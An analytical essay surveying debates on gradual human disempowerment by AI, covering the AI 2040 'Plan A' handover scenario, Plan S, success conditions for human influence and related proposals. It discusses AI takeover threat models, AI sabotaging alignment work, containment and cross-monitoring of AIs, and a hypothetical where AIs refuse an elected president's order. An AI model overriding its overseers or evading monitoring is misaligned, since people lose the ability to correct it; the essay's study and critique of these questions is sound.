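Kulveit and colleagues say that all of humanity could be disempowered. Their critics mostly find it more plausible that a few hundred owners and officials would end up with nearly all the power. If AI does what its owners want, the president of a country and the head of an AI company can ask whether they are about to lose control, get a true answer and change course. Such leaders are also few enough to make a deal with one another. One critic can imagine all humans losing their influence after researchers have solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Another participant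 puts the chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40%, and of a direct AI takeover at about 10%. These are personal guesses, and the 40% combines two outcomes that the first critic wants to keep separate.

Defenders of the paper answer that the people at the top of large institutions don't really control them. A chief executive who stops serving the company's interests soon loses the job. The defenders expect a ministry's AI to serve the ministry likewise, with the minister signing what it drafts. If it served the minister personally, they argue, that would be a big step towards personal rule, and others in the state would fight it.

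It isn't clear why leaders would accept the first arrangement if they understood it, but they might because each of them gains in the short term. A leader could agree to let an AI run things after their death in exchange for wealth and power for life, and others would then have to take similar deals to keep up. This is possible, but it requires many powerful people to choose badly for a long time.

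People disagree partly because they define "alignment" differently. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, most of the argument that people could gradually lose influence still holds. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, gradual disempowerment can't really happen, because preventing it is part of the definition. In a middle case, AI is obedient on tasks that people can check and subtly unhelpful on others. Critics doubt this would last, since millions of AI systems could work on fixing the problem. Those systems would either succeed or turn out to be sabotaging the work, and such sabotage would be an ordinary case of dangerous misalignment.

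The case that everyone would lose influence is weak unless AI is at least somewhat misaligned. The case that most people would lose it is much stronger, and that would be enough to end the influence of people in general. Unlike in a power grab, the owners and officials at the top needn't plan anything or break any law. They could end up there because they already held shares or offices when everyone else's work stopped mattering.

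### How every safeguard could hold

Suppose the invented country has reached the last column of the table, and an inspector checks it for takeover, theft, misuse and power grabs and finds none. Every AI obeys whoever runs it, nobody has stolen a model or used one to build a weapon, and elections take place on time.

All these checks are meant to detect a person or an AI doing something they had no right to do. Gradual disempowerment is a decline in how much institutions depend on people, and it can result entirely from legitimate actions. The share of tax revenue from wages fell from 75% to 10% because thousands of employers made lawful decisions, most of which saved money and some of which probably saved lives. It fell to 5% when the government, also lawfully, doubled its tax on other income. Stopping any one employer would have made almost no difference to the share.

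Good safeguards could even speed up people's loss of influence. A hospital that suspects its AI of lying will keep more doctors to check it, and a government that worries about stolen models will be slower to let AI run the tax office. Once the AI is honest and the models are secure, those reasons for keeping people disappear. Leaving AI unsafe would still be worse, because a takeover would end people's influence faster and more completely. But a plan that prevents takeover, theft and misuse removes some of the obstacles to replacing people. Unless the plan also limits how far institutions can do without people, it will still meet its success condition while people lose influence.

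### Would a peaceful decline be so bad?

People are often selfish, short-sighted and badly informed, and an aligned AI might govern better than they do. A critic of the paper compares insisting on human decisions with letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Handing decisions to such an AI could give people more of what they want. If the result were peace, long lives and plenty for everyone, many people might not much mind losing influence.

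The surgeon comparison leaves out the patient's ability to find another surgeon. Mohseni shows why this matters with a variation on the bargaining model. Satisfying people who care only about consumption takes few resources, so an AI with limited ambitions might willingly keep them comfortable. But if people also value the ability to correct the AI, they are better off than before only if the AI cares enough about them to accept correction. The same applies to a ruling group that controls the AI. A comfortable population that cannot correct its rulers depends on them and their successors staying kind.

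If people deliberately handed power to an AI, they could first discuss the terms, test the AI on less important decisions and agree on what would make them take power back. If they lose influence gradually, nobody chooses the final arrangement or checks whether it is good. Mowshowitz accepts that a future people don't control could in principle go well, but thinks the chances are especially bad if they lose control unintentionally. Even someone who would welcome rule by a wise AI has reason to want people to keep their influence until they decide to hand it over, because they need it to set the terms.

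## A plan that describes the years after alignment: AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a handover to AI. In its scenario, which follows the United States year by year, most people lose their jobs, researchers solve alignment, and in 2040 people give aligned AIs the final say over the most serious decisions. Most other plans stop at safety, and this is the clearest example of one that goes further.

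The AI Futures Project wants to prevent a power grab by people as well as a takeover by AIs. It thinks that even if a company aligned its AIs during the present race, one person or a tiny group would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world.

### The deal and the pause

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained the plan in an interview. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reduces it to four principles:

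1. Buy time. Governments forbid AI research from running away by itself, so superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years.
2. Publish the research. Companies make their methods public, which lets governments see what is happening.
3. Spread AI widely. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
4. Keep progress reversible. The United States and China can each destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, and it closely resembles MAIM.

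The two governments first have to find the chips. Inspectors from both countries would watch the few factories that make advanced chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander contributed to the scenario but writes only for himself. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

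| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to the deal |
| 2032–2033 | The American economy grows by about 85% a year, and the government starts paying everyone a dividend |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries stop making AI more capable once it matches the best human experts |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2038 | Alignment becomes a science |
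| 2039 | People begin to trust the AIs |
| 2040 | The handover takes place, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards |

In their summary of the Kokotajlo interview, Rodriguez and Cox compare the AI of the mid-2030s to a human population that doubles once or twice a year and works faster and more cheaply than people. Nobody has to trust this AI at first, because its data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, guards search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything it does. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one exists. During the pause, billions of copies of the AI work on alignment.

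Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the odds of governments adopting Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, while a column by the company Timewell, updated in October 2026, puts the authors' figure at 3–15%. Lawfare, which also interviewed Kokotajlo, reports that he has already changed his estimate, so both ranges may have been right at the time. Even with the plan in place, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

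AI 2040 also gives the deal only about an even chance of reaching 2040 without dissolving or badly weakening, and most of what the plan offers people depends on the deal.

### The dividend

With only 8% of Americans in work, most households would have no wages. The government in the scenario replaces wages with a citizen's dividend. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, which quotes the scenario, companies fund the dividend by paying for permits to add computing power and robots, and most of those fees go to American adults.

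A rough calculation shows how large these fees could be. The American limit in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. If every robot needed a new permit that year, the fees would come to

$$80 \text{ million} \times \$200{,}000 = \$16 \text{ trillion}$$

or nearly $60,000 for each American adult, before counting any fees for computing power. Permits might last longer than a year, which would lower the figure.

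Published accounts of the dividend disagree. Webull has it starting at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035. Alexander has it starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. Webull's figures are probably more reliable, because they come with quotations from the scenario and fit its other rules better. The dividend rises with the production of computing power, which the deal allows to grow fourfold a year at most. At that rate, the two starting amounts could reach no more than

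$$45{,}000 \times 4^3 = 2{,}880{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 25{,}000 \times 4^2 = 400{,}000$$

dollars by 2035. One million is well within the limit, but 1.6 million is four times too high. Alexander adjusts the amounts for extreme deflation, which may explain the difference.

Either way, people become very rich by today's standards. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which the average person's wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is growth of about 70% a year.

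### Many advisers instead of one

Most people in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depend on a single superintelligent adviser, while in Plan A they have many. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, all under the same limit on capability. Someone who suspects an adviser of favouring the company that made it can consult a competitor's model. Because companies publish their methods, it would also be harder for them to give a model a secret loyalty.

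The authors hope that AI forecasters will advise voters, politicians and journalists. Alexander says trustworthy AIs could convince people that a policy would work and that the alternative was mass poverty or rule by a few technology owners. This is the plan's main explanation of why American politicians behave so well in the 2030s. It depends on the forecasters being very persuasive, since politicians today often ignore good advice they find inconvenient.

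In AI 2040's scenario, lie detectors become reliable for both people and AIs in 2037. Voters could then find out whether a candidate meant to protect the dividend. One sympathetic reviewer gives about a 70% chance that the detectors will arrive in time, but worries about AIs that sincerely but wrongly believe they are aligned. A government could also use the detectors to question its opponents, so people would need a right to refuse the test.

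The reviewer is about 70% confident that the plan would produce many AIs of roughly equal strength. A commenter on the launch post is more doubtful that the companies would stay independent. The commenter argues that if AI dominated the 2028 election, a candidate who promised to nationalise the companies could easily win more support than rivals with milder proposals, and that the government already has the legal power to do it. The commenter complains that the scenario omits this possibility. If it happened, people would get both their income and much of their advice from the state.

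### An order the AIs refuse

Alexander divides government after the handover into two layers. AIs take over the "sovereignty layer", which covers decisions that could end in disaster, such as launching nuclear weapons or breaking the deal with China. People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. In Alexander's example, someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, and the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

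Few people would object to that refusal, but other refusals would be more controversial. Suppose the AIs advise waiting until 2060 to build superintelligence, and the limits on growth stay in place until then. In 2044 an American candidate promises to leave the deal, arguing that it is holding the country back. The campaign belongs to the policy layer, so the AIs don't interfere. Voters consult their advisers, hear conflicting forecasts and elect the candidate. Congress approves, and the new president orders the inspectors out of the data centres.

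The AIs refuse to carry out the order, because a breakdown of the deal is one of the dangers the handover should prevent. The president could try to negotiate new terms with China, or insist that leaving a treaty is ordinary policy, as it is today, and that the AIs have overstepped. Alexander doesn't say who would settle that dispute. If the AIs settled it themselves, they could decide how much belonged to the policy layer.

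They might well be right to refuse, since leaving could restart the race. But a majority would then have voted for something that no election could bring about. The boundary is fairly clear for nuclear missiles but much less clear for the police, the army's ordinary weapons or the computers that pay the dividend. The split is Alexander's own account, and the scenario's heading for 2040, "Passing the Torch to AIs", suggests a broader transfer.

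### Does income plus a vote give people leverage?

Plan A accepts that AI will replace people in most of the jobs that now give them leverage. It does more than other plans to address competition between countries. The United States and China limit their growth to one doubling a year and jointly raise the cap on AI capability, so either could keep people in important posts without falling far behind the other. But employers can still replace their staff, and by 2037 they have replaced nearly everyone.

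The federal government would then have little need for people's work. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* calculates that 84% of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which RAND counts as taxes on labour. In the scenario, permit fees could replace much of this revenue. Only the 8% with jobs could still strike, though some of them might be hard to replace.

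People would have some other ways to apply pressure. Someone with $1 million a year could save half of it and buy shares, so ordinary families might own a large part of the economy within a few years. A government that wanted this wealth would have to confiscate it openly. People could also pay for lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns. With dozens of AI companies, none would provide enough of the government's revenue to dictate terms, and all would need permits. But the dividend is paid in money, even though it rises with computing power, so its recipients would have no chips to withhold. They might have that option under the proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues to give the public a share of computing power.

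In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven economic policies and consider agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare and resilience. A million-dollar dividend would greatly improve people's welfare, but how much agency it gave them would depend on whether they could stop the government from cutting it.

Alaska has tried this on a small scale. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the next year the state supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide how much to pay. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised full dividends, but in the following years the legislature kept paying less than the old formula would have given. The vote helped preserve the dividend but did not restore the full amount, in a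 state where most adults still worked.

Plan A would add a protection that Alaskans don't have. After 2040, a president who lost an election couldn't use the most dangerous weapons to stay in office, because the AIs would refuse. If the AIs also protected elections and the courts, people might not need the power to strike. People's influence would then depend on the AIs' character, because humans would govern with the AIs' permission. Alexander writes that the AIs will "continue to let humans run the policy layer" because they are aligned.

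This protection comes only with the handover in 2040, but nearly everyone is out of work by 2037. For about three years, people have neither the leverage that came with their jobs nor AIs that can guarantee their vote. Governments and companies also choose the AIs' values during this period. Alexander expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. A one-party state would probably choose loyalty to the party, and the handover would then leave its most dangerous weapons with an AI that would always defend the regime.

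### Could people undo the handover?

Until 2040, the United States and China can stop AI progress by destroying each other's chips. After the handover, AIs would have the final say on decisions such as whether to bomb a data centre. The principle of keeping progress reversible therefore seems to stop applying when people would need it most. The principle is also hard to reconcile with publishing the research because, as one commenter points out, governments couldn't make a discovery secret again after requiring companies to reveal it.

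Alexander hopes researchers can prove the AIs aligned, or at least corrigible. But a corrigible AI that obeyed the president would also return its powers to a president who was planning a coup. To prevent this, the AI could obey only decisions made through a slow public procedure, such as two referendums held a year apart, but Alexander proposes nothing of this kind. One commentator who wants governments to take Plan A seriously thinks people would have no leverage over the AIs once the handover was complete.

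The most persistent criticism of the handover comes from a consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to find faults in the scenario. The consultant thinks two years is far too short to go from a science of alignment to a transfer of power, because even if experts were confident, most people couldn't understand the change and consent to it that quickly. The consultant also objects that international regulators would have to coordinate the handover, even though each country's citizens might prefer to decide for themselves how much influence AI should have there.

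The consultant also complains that readers can't tell whether AI 2040's authors want a handover in 2040 or merely consider it the best they can realistically hope for. The sympathetic reviewer similarly noticed that the story makes the handover look like a success, but the authors seem careful not to call it wise. They have replied by pointing to a supplement that separates what they want from what they included for realism, and they would reportedly prefer a slower handover. The consultant had advised them to remove every date after the deal, but a defender answers that nobody could examine such a story properly without dates.

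Alexander says the authors would recommend going slower if circumstances called for it, such as giving the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to make superintelligence safe. But this extra time would come after the handover, so it would not help people who wanted longer to decide about the handover itself.

### Dividing up the galaxies

AI 2040 leaves space to an epilogue, out of concern that officials in Washington would find it weird in the main text. In the epilogue, superintelligent AIs consult with governments and help people divide up the rest of the universe. Everyone receives a share, and auctions determine how many galaxies each owner ends up with. Owners may not practise slavery or torture, though AI 2040 acknowledges that these might be hard to define precisely, even for a superintelligence.

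A critic argues in *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* that this would turn the distribution of wealth before AGI into permanent property rights. Rich people could buy other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass, although its members would be rich by the standards of 2026. The critic would be grateful for the future in *AI 2040* as a whole, and objects only to treating this part of it as an acceptable default. A commenter on the epilogue doubts that rich people could buy so much, because all the money on Earth might buy only a small minority of the shares. That depends on when people sell. Someone who sold a galaxy before understanding what it was worth could get a tiny fraction of its value. A ban on permanent sales would prevent this.

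Some also worry that owners could tell their AIs to keep them, and perhaps their descendants, faithful to a religion or ideology forever. Others reply that dogmas have rarely stayed the same for more than a few centuries, and that settlers could have a right to leave. But past believers had no machines that could stop them from changing their minds.

Owning a galaxy wouldn't necessarily give anyone a say in common affairs. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that public goods, such as research or defence, now depend on governments that can tax people and let them vote on how to spend the money. Scattered owners would have trouble replacing this system. The paper develops a suggestion from the scenario's supplement on space to enforce property rights through rules for every probe sent to colonise space. The rules would last a very long time, so it would matter a great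 deal who wrote them.

One of the authors has said that by this stage people should mostly leave such problems to the AIs, and that the epilogue only sketches a possible solution. This is a sensible way to treat guesses about the distant future. It also shows that the authors expect AIs to shape much more than the use of nuclear weapons.

### Would governments go along with it?

Alexander admits that the American government in the scenario makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they really might. The consultant thinks the plan pays too much attention to China and too little to politics at home. American parties already fear that their opponents will use AI against them, and Chinese leaders fear losing control of their population, so both countries may become cautious even without a treaty. A treaty would last longer if it were based on existing national laws. One that leaders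 imposed could help them consolidate power, which would defeat one of the plan's main purposes.

The authors have since done some work on this. Timewell reports that they published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

Other critics doubt that China would accept a deal that preserved an American lead, or that the United States would accept one that didn't. Alexander thinks China might welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. The sympathetic reviewer expects the limit on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit that allowed each country the same number of robots per person would take away China's advantage, and the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had.

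Some opponents regard any control over computing power as authoritarian. Kokotajlo answers that the rules mostly concern giant clusters of chips, and that the ideas themselves would be public. Another objection is that nobody could keep political control over millions of AIs as clever as the greatest mathematicians, however closely people watched them. AI 2040 relies on monitoring and puts the chance of a secret project reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10%. Monitoring addresses the fear of hidden AIs better than the fear of legal ones, which would be advising every ministry.

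The consultant also expects the economy to change more slowly than in the scenario, because AI's effects have so far lagged well behind its test results. If so, people would keep the leverage their work gives them for much longer than the authors predict. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth have exceeded the forecasts in *AI 2027*. He added that AI's use in AI research, which is also speeding up, may be its most important effect.

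### Plan S

"AI 2040" compares Plan A with four alternatives and rates Plan S, for "shutdown", the most promising. Plan S is an almost complete pause with no fixed end. Every major country bans AI research, and computer scientists come to regard it much as biologists regard human cloning. Progress slows to a tenth of its earlier pace or less.

While it lasts, the shutdown preserves people's influence much better than Plan A does. Rodriguez and Cox report that even if AI had stopped improving in mid-2026, it would still have changed society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. That would be a great upheaval, but the internet left most people in work. In Plan A, only seven or eight years after the deal, fewer than one in ten Americans has a job.

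AI 2040 prefers Plan A mainly because its authors don't think a shutdown would last. Alexander cites New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. During a shutdown, secret projects would also have longer to catch up, and chips would keep improving. Plan A gives people a reason to support the deal by paying them a large dividend, which a country under Plan S couldn't afford. The sympathetic reviewer adds that a taboo by itself wouldn't slow research tenfold, and that governments would need intrusive surveillance to enforce the ban.

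Plan S also allows chip factories to keep expanding slowly. One commenter thinks this is a mistake because developers would have far more computing power when the pause ended, which would make an intelligence explosion much faster. The commenter would shrink the factories and ban research into better chips.

Larsen would like to see rival plans written as similarly detailed scenarios, and a detailed version of Plan S would make its comparison with Plan A fairer. The better choice depends largely on how long each deal could last. If any deal would collapse within about ten years, Plan A makes better use of the time because it puts billions of AIs to work on alignment. If a shutdown could hold for 50 years, people could spend those decades debating the terms of a handover while employers and governments still needed them.

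## What a success condition for human influence would have to specify

A government could adopt Plan A or Plan S and still have no way to tell whether its citizens were keeping their influence. It would need a success condition that specifies whose influence has to last, over which decisions and for how long, how effective it must be, and whether people can recover it after giving it up.

Four invented countries help to test possible conditions:

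- In the dividend state, adults vote in fair elections and receive $60,000 a year. Machines do nearly all the work, including that of the police and army, and they obey whoever is in office.
- In the trustee state, an aligned AI governs. It asks people what they want and serves them very well, but nobody can dismiss it.
- In the contract state, parliament has hired AIs to run the hospitals and the power grid. It can cancel the contract by a simple vote. Cancelling would cost 1% of a year's national income in the first year, and the cost rises by half every year.
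- In the handover state, 70% of voters chose, after two years of honest public debate, to give AIs the final say on everything for ever.

The dividend and trustee states should fail a good condition, however pleasant they are to live in, because people there can't change anything that those in charge want to keep. The contract state should meet the condition at first and fail it later. The handover state is harder to judge, because its people used their influence to give that influence up.

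### Power over people and power to do things

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the ability to take a wide range of actions, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients get more years to live as they like.

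Bales describes three ways to be disempowered. People are dominated when someone has illegitimate power over them. They are incapacitated when they can no longer build a good life, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales is writing about AIs that seize power, but human rulers can also dominate and incapacitate people.

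The abundance that transition plans promise is mostly power to do things. A $60,000 dividend protects people well against incapacitation, but a government that can stop paying it still has power over them.

The trustee state is a harder case. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the coach acts for their good. A defender of the trustee could claim the same, but players can usually leave a team, while people in the trustee state can't withdraw their consent. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use that power against people's interests. A perfectly aligned trustee might never want to, but people would have no remedy if they were wrong about its alignment.

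### Whose influence, and over what

Bales defines disenfranchisement as something that happens to humanity as a whole. By this definition, humanity would still have its influence if a single human dictator made every important decision. The definition suits a paper about AI takeover, but the committee in *AI 2027* would satisfy a success condition based on it. A condition for human influence has to cover people who neither run AI nor own much of it. It should also specify which countries it applies to and whether it protects people who are too young to vote or not yet born.

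A success condition for human influence can't cover every decision. Nobody loses much if an AI times the traffic lights, for example. At the other extreme, Bales imagines that humanity keeps a flourishing Earth while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would run their own affairs but have no say in nearly everything else that happened. Bales leaves open whether this would be bad or even count as disempowerment.

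A planner can avoid settling that question by starting with the decisions that protect all the others: who may vote, who commands the police and the army, who sets the AIs' instructions, and how income and computing power are divided. People who keep control of these can take back other decisions later.

### How effective

The simplest success condition would require that every adult keep the vote, and the dividend state meets it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how elections could continue while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

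A better draft of the success condition would cover what happens in a conflict. Suppose 60% of voters want a higher dividend, and the government and the largest AI companies don't. If people have effective influence, they get it within, say, two elections. In the dividend state, they might not, because a government that ignored the election results would still have the police and the army.

The dividend state could meet a success condition for human influence if the machines enforced election results and no official could secretly retrain them. A condition that required everyone to stay employed would wrongly rule out this version of the state. Relying on one safeguard would still be risky, since someone might find a way to retrain the machines. A cautious condition would require at least two sources of leverage that are unlikely to fail together, such as law-abiding AI and widely spread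 ownership.

The conflict test works only when people know what they want. Bales notes that shaping someone's beliefs and preferences is also a way to exercise power. If the government's AI talked voters out of wanting a higher dividend, there would be no conflict to observe.

### For how long, and at what price

In the contract state, cancelling costs little at first. By the fifth year it would cost

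$$1\% \times 1.5^4 \approx 5.1\%$$

of a year's national income, and by the tenth year about 38%. Parliament's legal right to cancel stays the same throughout. A condition that looked only at this right would accept the contract for ever, and one that required cancelling to be free would reject it on the first day, although replacing any useful service costs something.

The condition therefore needs a ceiling. Any figure would be partly arbitrary, but the contract would stay under a 5% ceiling for four years. The government could check the cost with rehearsals, for instance by having one region's hospitals work without the AI for a week each year. To stay under the ceiling, it would have to keep training and paying doctors and engineers it hardly needed, as a kind of insurance.

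The condition must also specify how long people have to keep their influence. If the requirement ends in 2050, a plan could count as a success even if people were going to lose their influence in 2051. A rolling condition avoids this by requiring each electorate to leave the next one at least as able to change course as it was.

### Voting it all away

The handover state fails the rolling condition. Some people will object because 70% of well-informed voters wanted the handover, and forbidding it would protect their influence by overriding their choice.

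A good precedent for such a rule is that people may use their brains to serve an employer for a while but may not sell themselves into slavery. Fisher (2025) makes this comparison in *Liberty by Design* to argue that citizens shouldn't be able to give away their share of computing power. It applies at least as well to a whole country's final decisions, because the handover binds the 30% who voted against it and everyone born later, while a person who sold themselves into slavery would bind only themselves.

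But a permanent ban on handovers would bind later generations too. Bales raises a further difficulty. If AIs turned out to have moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the say. (Bales adds that this wouldn't make such a society desirable beforehand, when people were still deciding whether to create those AIs.)

The best compromise is probably to accept a handover that a later vote can end and reject one that nobody can undo. Anyone who wants to allow a permanent handover should write that exception into the condition and specify how large a majority it needs and how many times people must vote.

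If that is right, the drafts perform as follows:

| Draft condition | Dividend state | Trustee state | Contract state | Handover state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are well off | Wrongly passes | Wrongly passes | Wrongly passes from the fifth year | Wrongly passes if the AIs are kind |
| Some humans control the AI | Wrongly passes | Rightly fails | Wrongly passes from the fifth year | Rightly fails |
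| Every adult can vote in fair elections | Wrongly passes | Rightly fails | Wrongly passes from the fifth year | Wrongly passes if elections continue for lesser matters |
| Voters can undo any delegation for free | Rightly fails | Rightly fails | Wrongly fails from the start | Rightly fails |
| Voters can overrule whoever runs the AI, at a bearable cost, and so can later voters | Rightly fails | Rightly fails | Rightly passes for four years, then fails | Rightly fails |

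### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Economists already track the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of the economy separately from that of other capital, and track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in the courts and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still work.

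The last of these is closest to what a success condition needs, but it is the least specific. Repeating Gilens and Page's study every few years could measure it, but would give little warning of further decline because their estimate of average citizens' influence was already near zero.

Measures of dependence might give an earlier warning. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that modern democracy arose from an unusual set of conditions that may not last. A government could track some of those conditions directly:

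- the share of its revenue that comes from wages;
- how long essential services would keep running if their human staff walked out;
- the share of police and military tasks that need a person who could refuse;
- the number of households that could live for a year without a state payment;
- the cost of returning to human staff, as measured in rehearsals.

A government could manipulate any one of these indicators. If it created millions of makeshift jobs, the wage share would rise, but a strike by those workers would cause little disruption. Several indicators together would be harder to fake. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers don't know the thresholds at which people's influence becomes critically weak, so for now the direction of change is probably more informative than the level.

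### What 1.5 million conversations can tell

*Who's in Charge?* studies how people defer to AI. Anthropic researchers Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain conducted the study with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

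The ratings covered three dangers: that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would leave moral judgements to Claude, and that the user would let Claude make decisions or take actions that ought to express the user's own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them, and came back for the next instruction. The researchers mostly rated the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values or does next.

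The most common severe rating was for potential to distort reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

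The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more often than to the average conversation. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs were also more satisfied than average, whereas users who regretted something they had done were less satisfied. Satisfaction surveys could therefore badly mislead a government that relied on them to find out whether AI was undermining people's judgement. Ordinary training might not solve the problem either, because a standard model of human preferences did little to favour or discourage disempowering answers on 360 prompts designed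 to invite them.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data don't show whether Claude changed, people became more willing to confide in it, or different people started leaving ratings. The study also covers only Claude, looks at each conversation separately, and relies on classifiers that make mistakes. In tests, over 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

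The study's definition of empowerment matters more when it is used as a success condition. Under that definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, so a country whose people had no influence could get a perfect score. The study's method is still useful because it can help show whether voters' opinions are their own, which the conflict test misses.

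### Proposals that aim at influence

Kulveit and colleagues list ways to slow the loss of human influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important industries. These measures would probably be stopgaps. Companies would have more reason to evade them as they became more expensive to follow. If only some countries adopted them, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least influence.

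*Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes strengthening people's influence through faster democratic processes, AI delegates that represent their interests, and laws they can understand. But it warns that using one institution to fix another can move the problem elsewhere. If the state makes up for lost wages, for example, it gains leverage over the people it pays. The paper concludes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

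#### Fisher's checks and balances

Jordan Fisher's proposals are more specific. The longer web edition of *Liberty by Design* assumes that AI is safe and aligned with its users, and asks how people can influence institutions that no longer depend on their work. Fisher would give Congress AI as capable as the president's and as much computing power. Congress's AI would monitor everything the executive's AI did, and Congress could quickly cut off funding for the executive's computing. All government AI would have to refuse unconstitutional orders.

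Someone would also have to check the AIs that do the checking. Fisher proposes that people audit the first powerful AIs while people still build them, and that those AIs then audit their successors. Several independently built AIs would inspect one another, so that a single compromised system couldn't corrupt the rest. The auditing has to start before AI development is fully automated, which leaves little time.

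Every citizen would own a "computational birthright", a guaranteed amount of computing power that they couldn't sell or give away. The ban on selling fixes a weakness in Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of a public share. In Fisher's story, a president seeks approval for an AI that secretly accepts unconstitutional orders. A cyberattack leaves Congress without enough computing power to audit the AI, but a million citizens pool theirs and expose the flaw.

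Equal computing power is a good test because Fisher assumes that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and because an auditor could measure it. But the citizens succeed partly because the president's existing AIs still obey the law and nobody has switched off the citizens' computers. A legal right to computing power needs someone to enforce it. Fisher also accepts a largely automated government, so voters might be able to overrule its AIs but would have few human staff to fall back on, which leaves the contract state's problem unsolved.

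#### Drago and Laine on staying relevant

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) doubt that better institutions would last without economic leverage behind them. The title alludes to the resource curse, a name for the problems of oil states. Their plan has three parts: avert catastrophes by making the world harder to attack, spread AI to ordinary people, and democratise institutions.

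The first part is partly meant to prevent centralisation, since security threats give governments a reason to demand control of AI. Aschenbrenner's case for a national project shows how strong that reason can seem. For the second part, Drago and Laine want developers in the short term to build tools that make people more productive. Later, each person's AI would be aligned with that person, and everyone would have some control in the AI economy.

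Their implied condition is stricter than Fisher's, because people must stay economically relevant as well as politically protected. The dividend state would fail it even if the machines enforced every election. The condition is probably too strict if law-abiding AI can be made very reliable, and sensible if it can't. It may also be hard to satisfy, because once an AI can do a job alone, a person who owns a loyal copy contributes little beyond permission to use it, and companies might easily get that from someone else.

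#### Reforming the institutions that exist

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect more time than Fisher does. They think AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but also as needing serious reform. They also want society to become more resilient, so that its safety depends less on alignment. They announced the essay's research agenda along with STABL, a new organisation to pursue it.

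Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who ignore the obstacles that slow AI down and people who defend every obstacle. If AI finds new drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how to make the trials faster without defeating their purpose.

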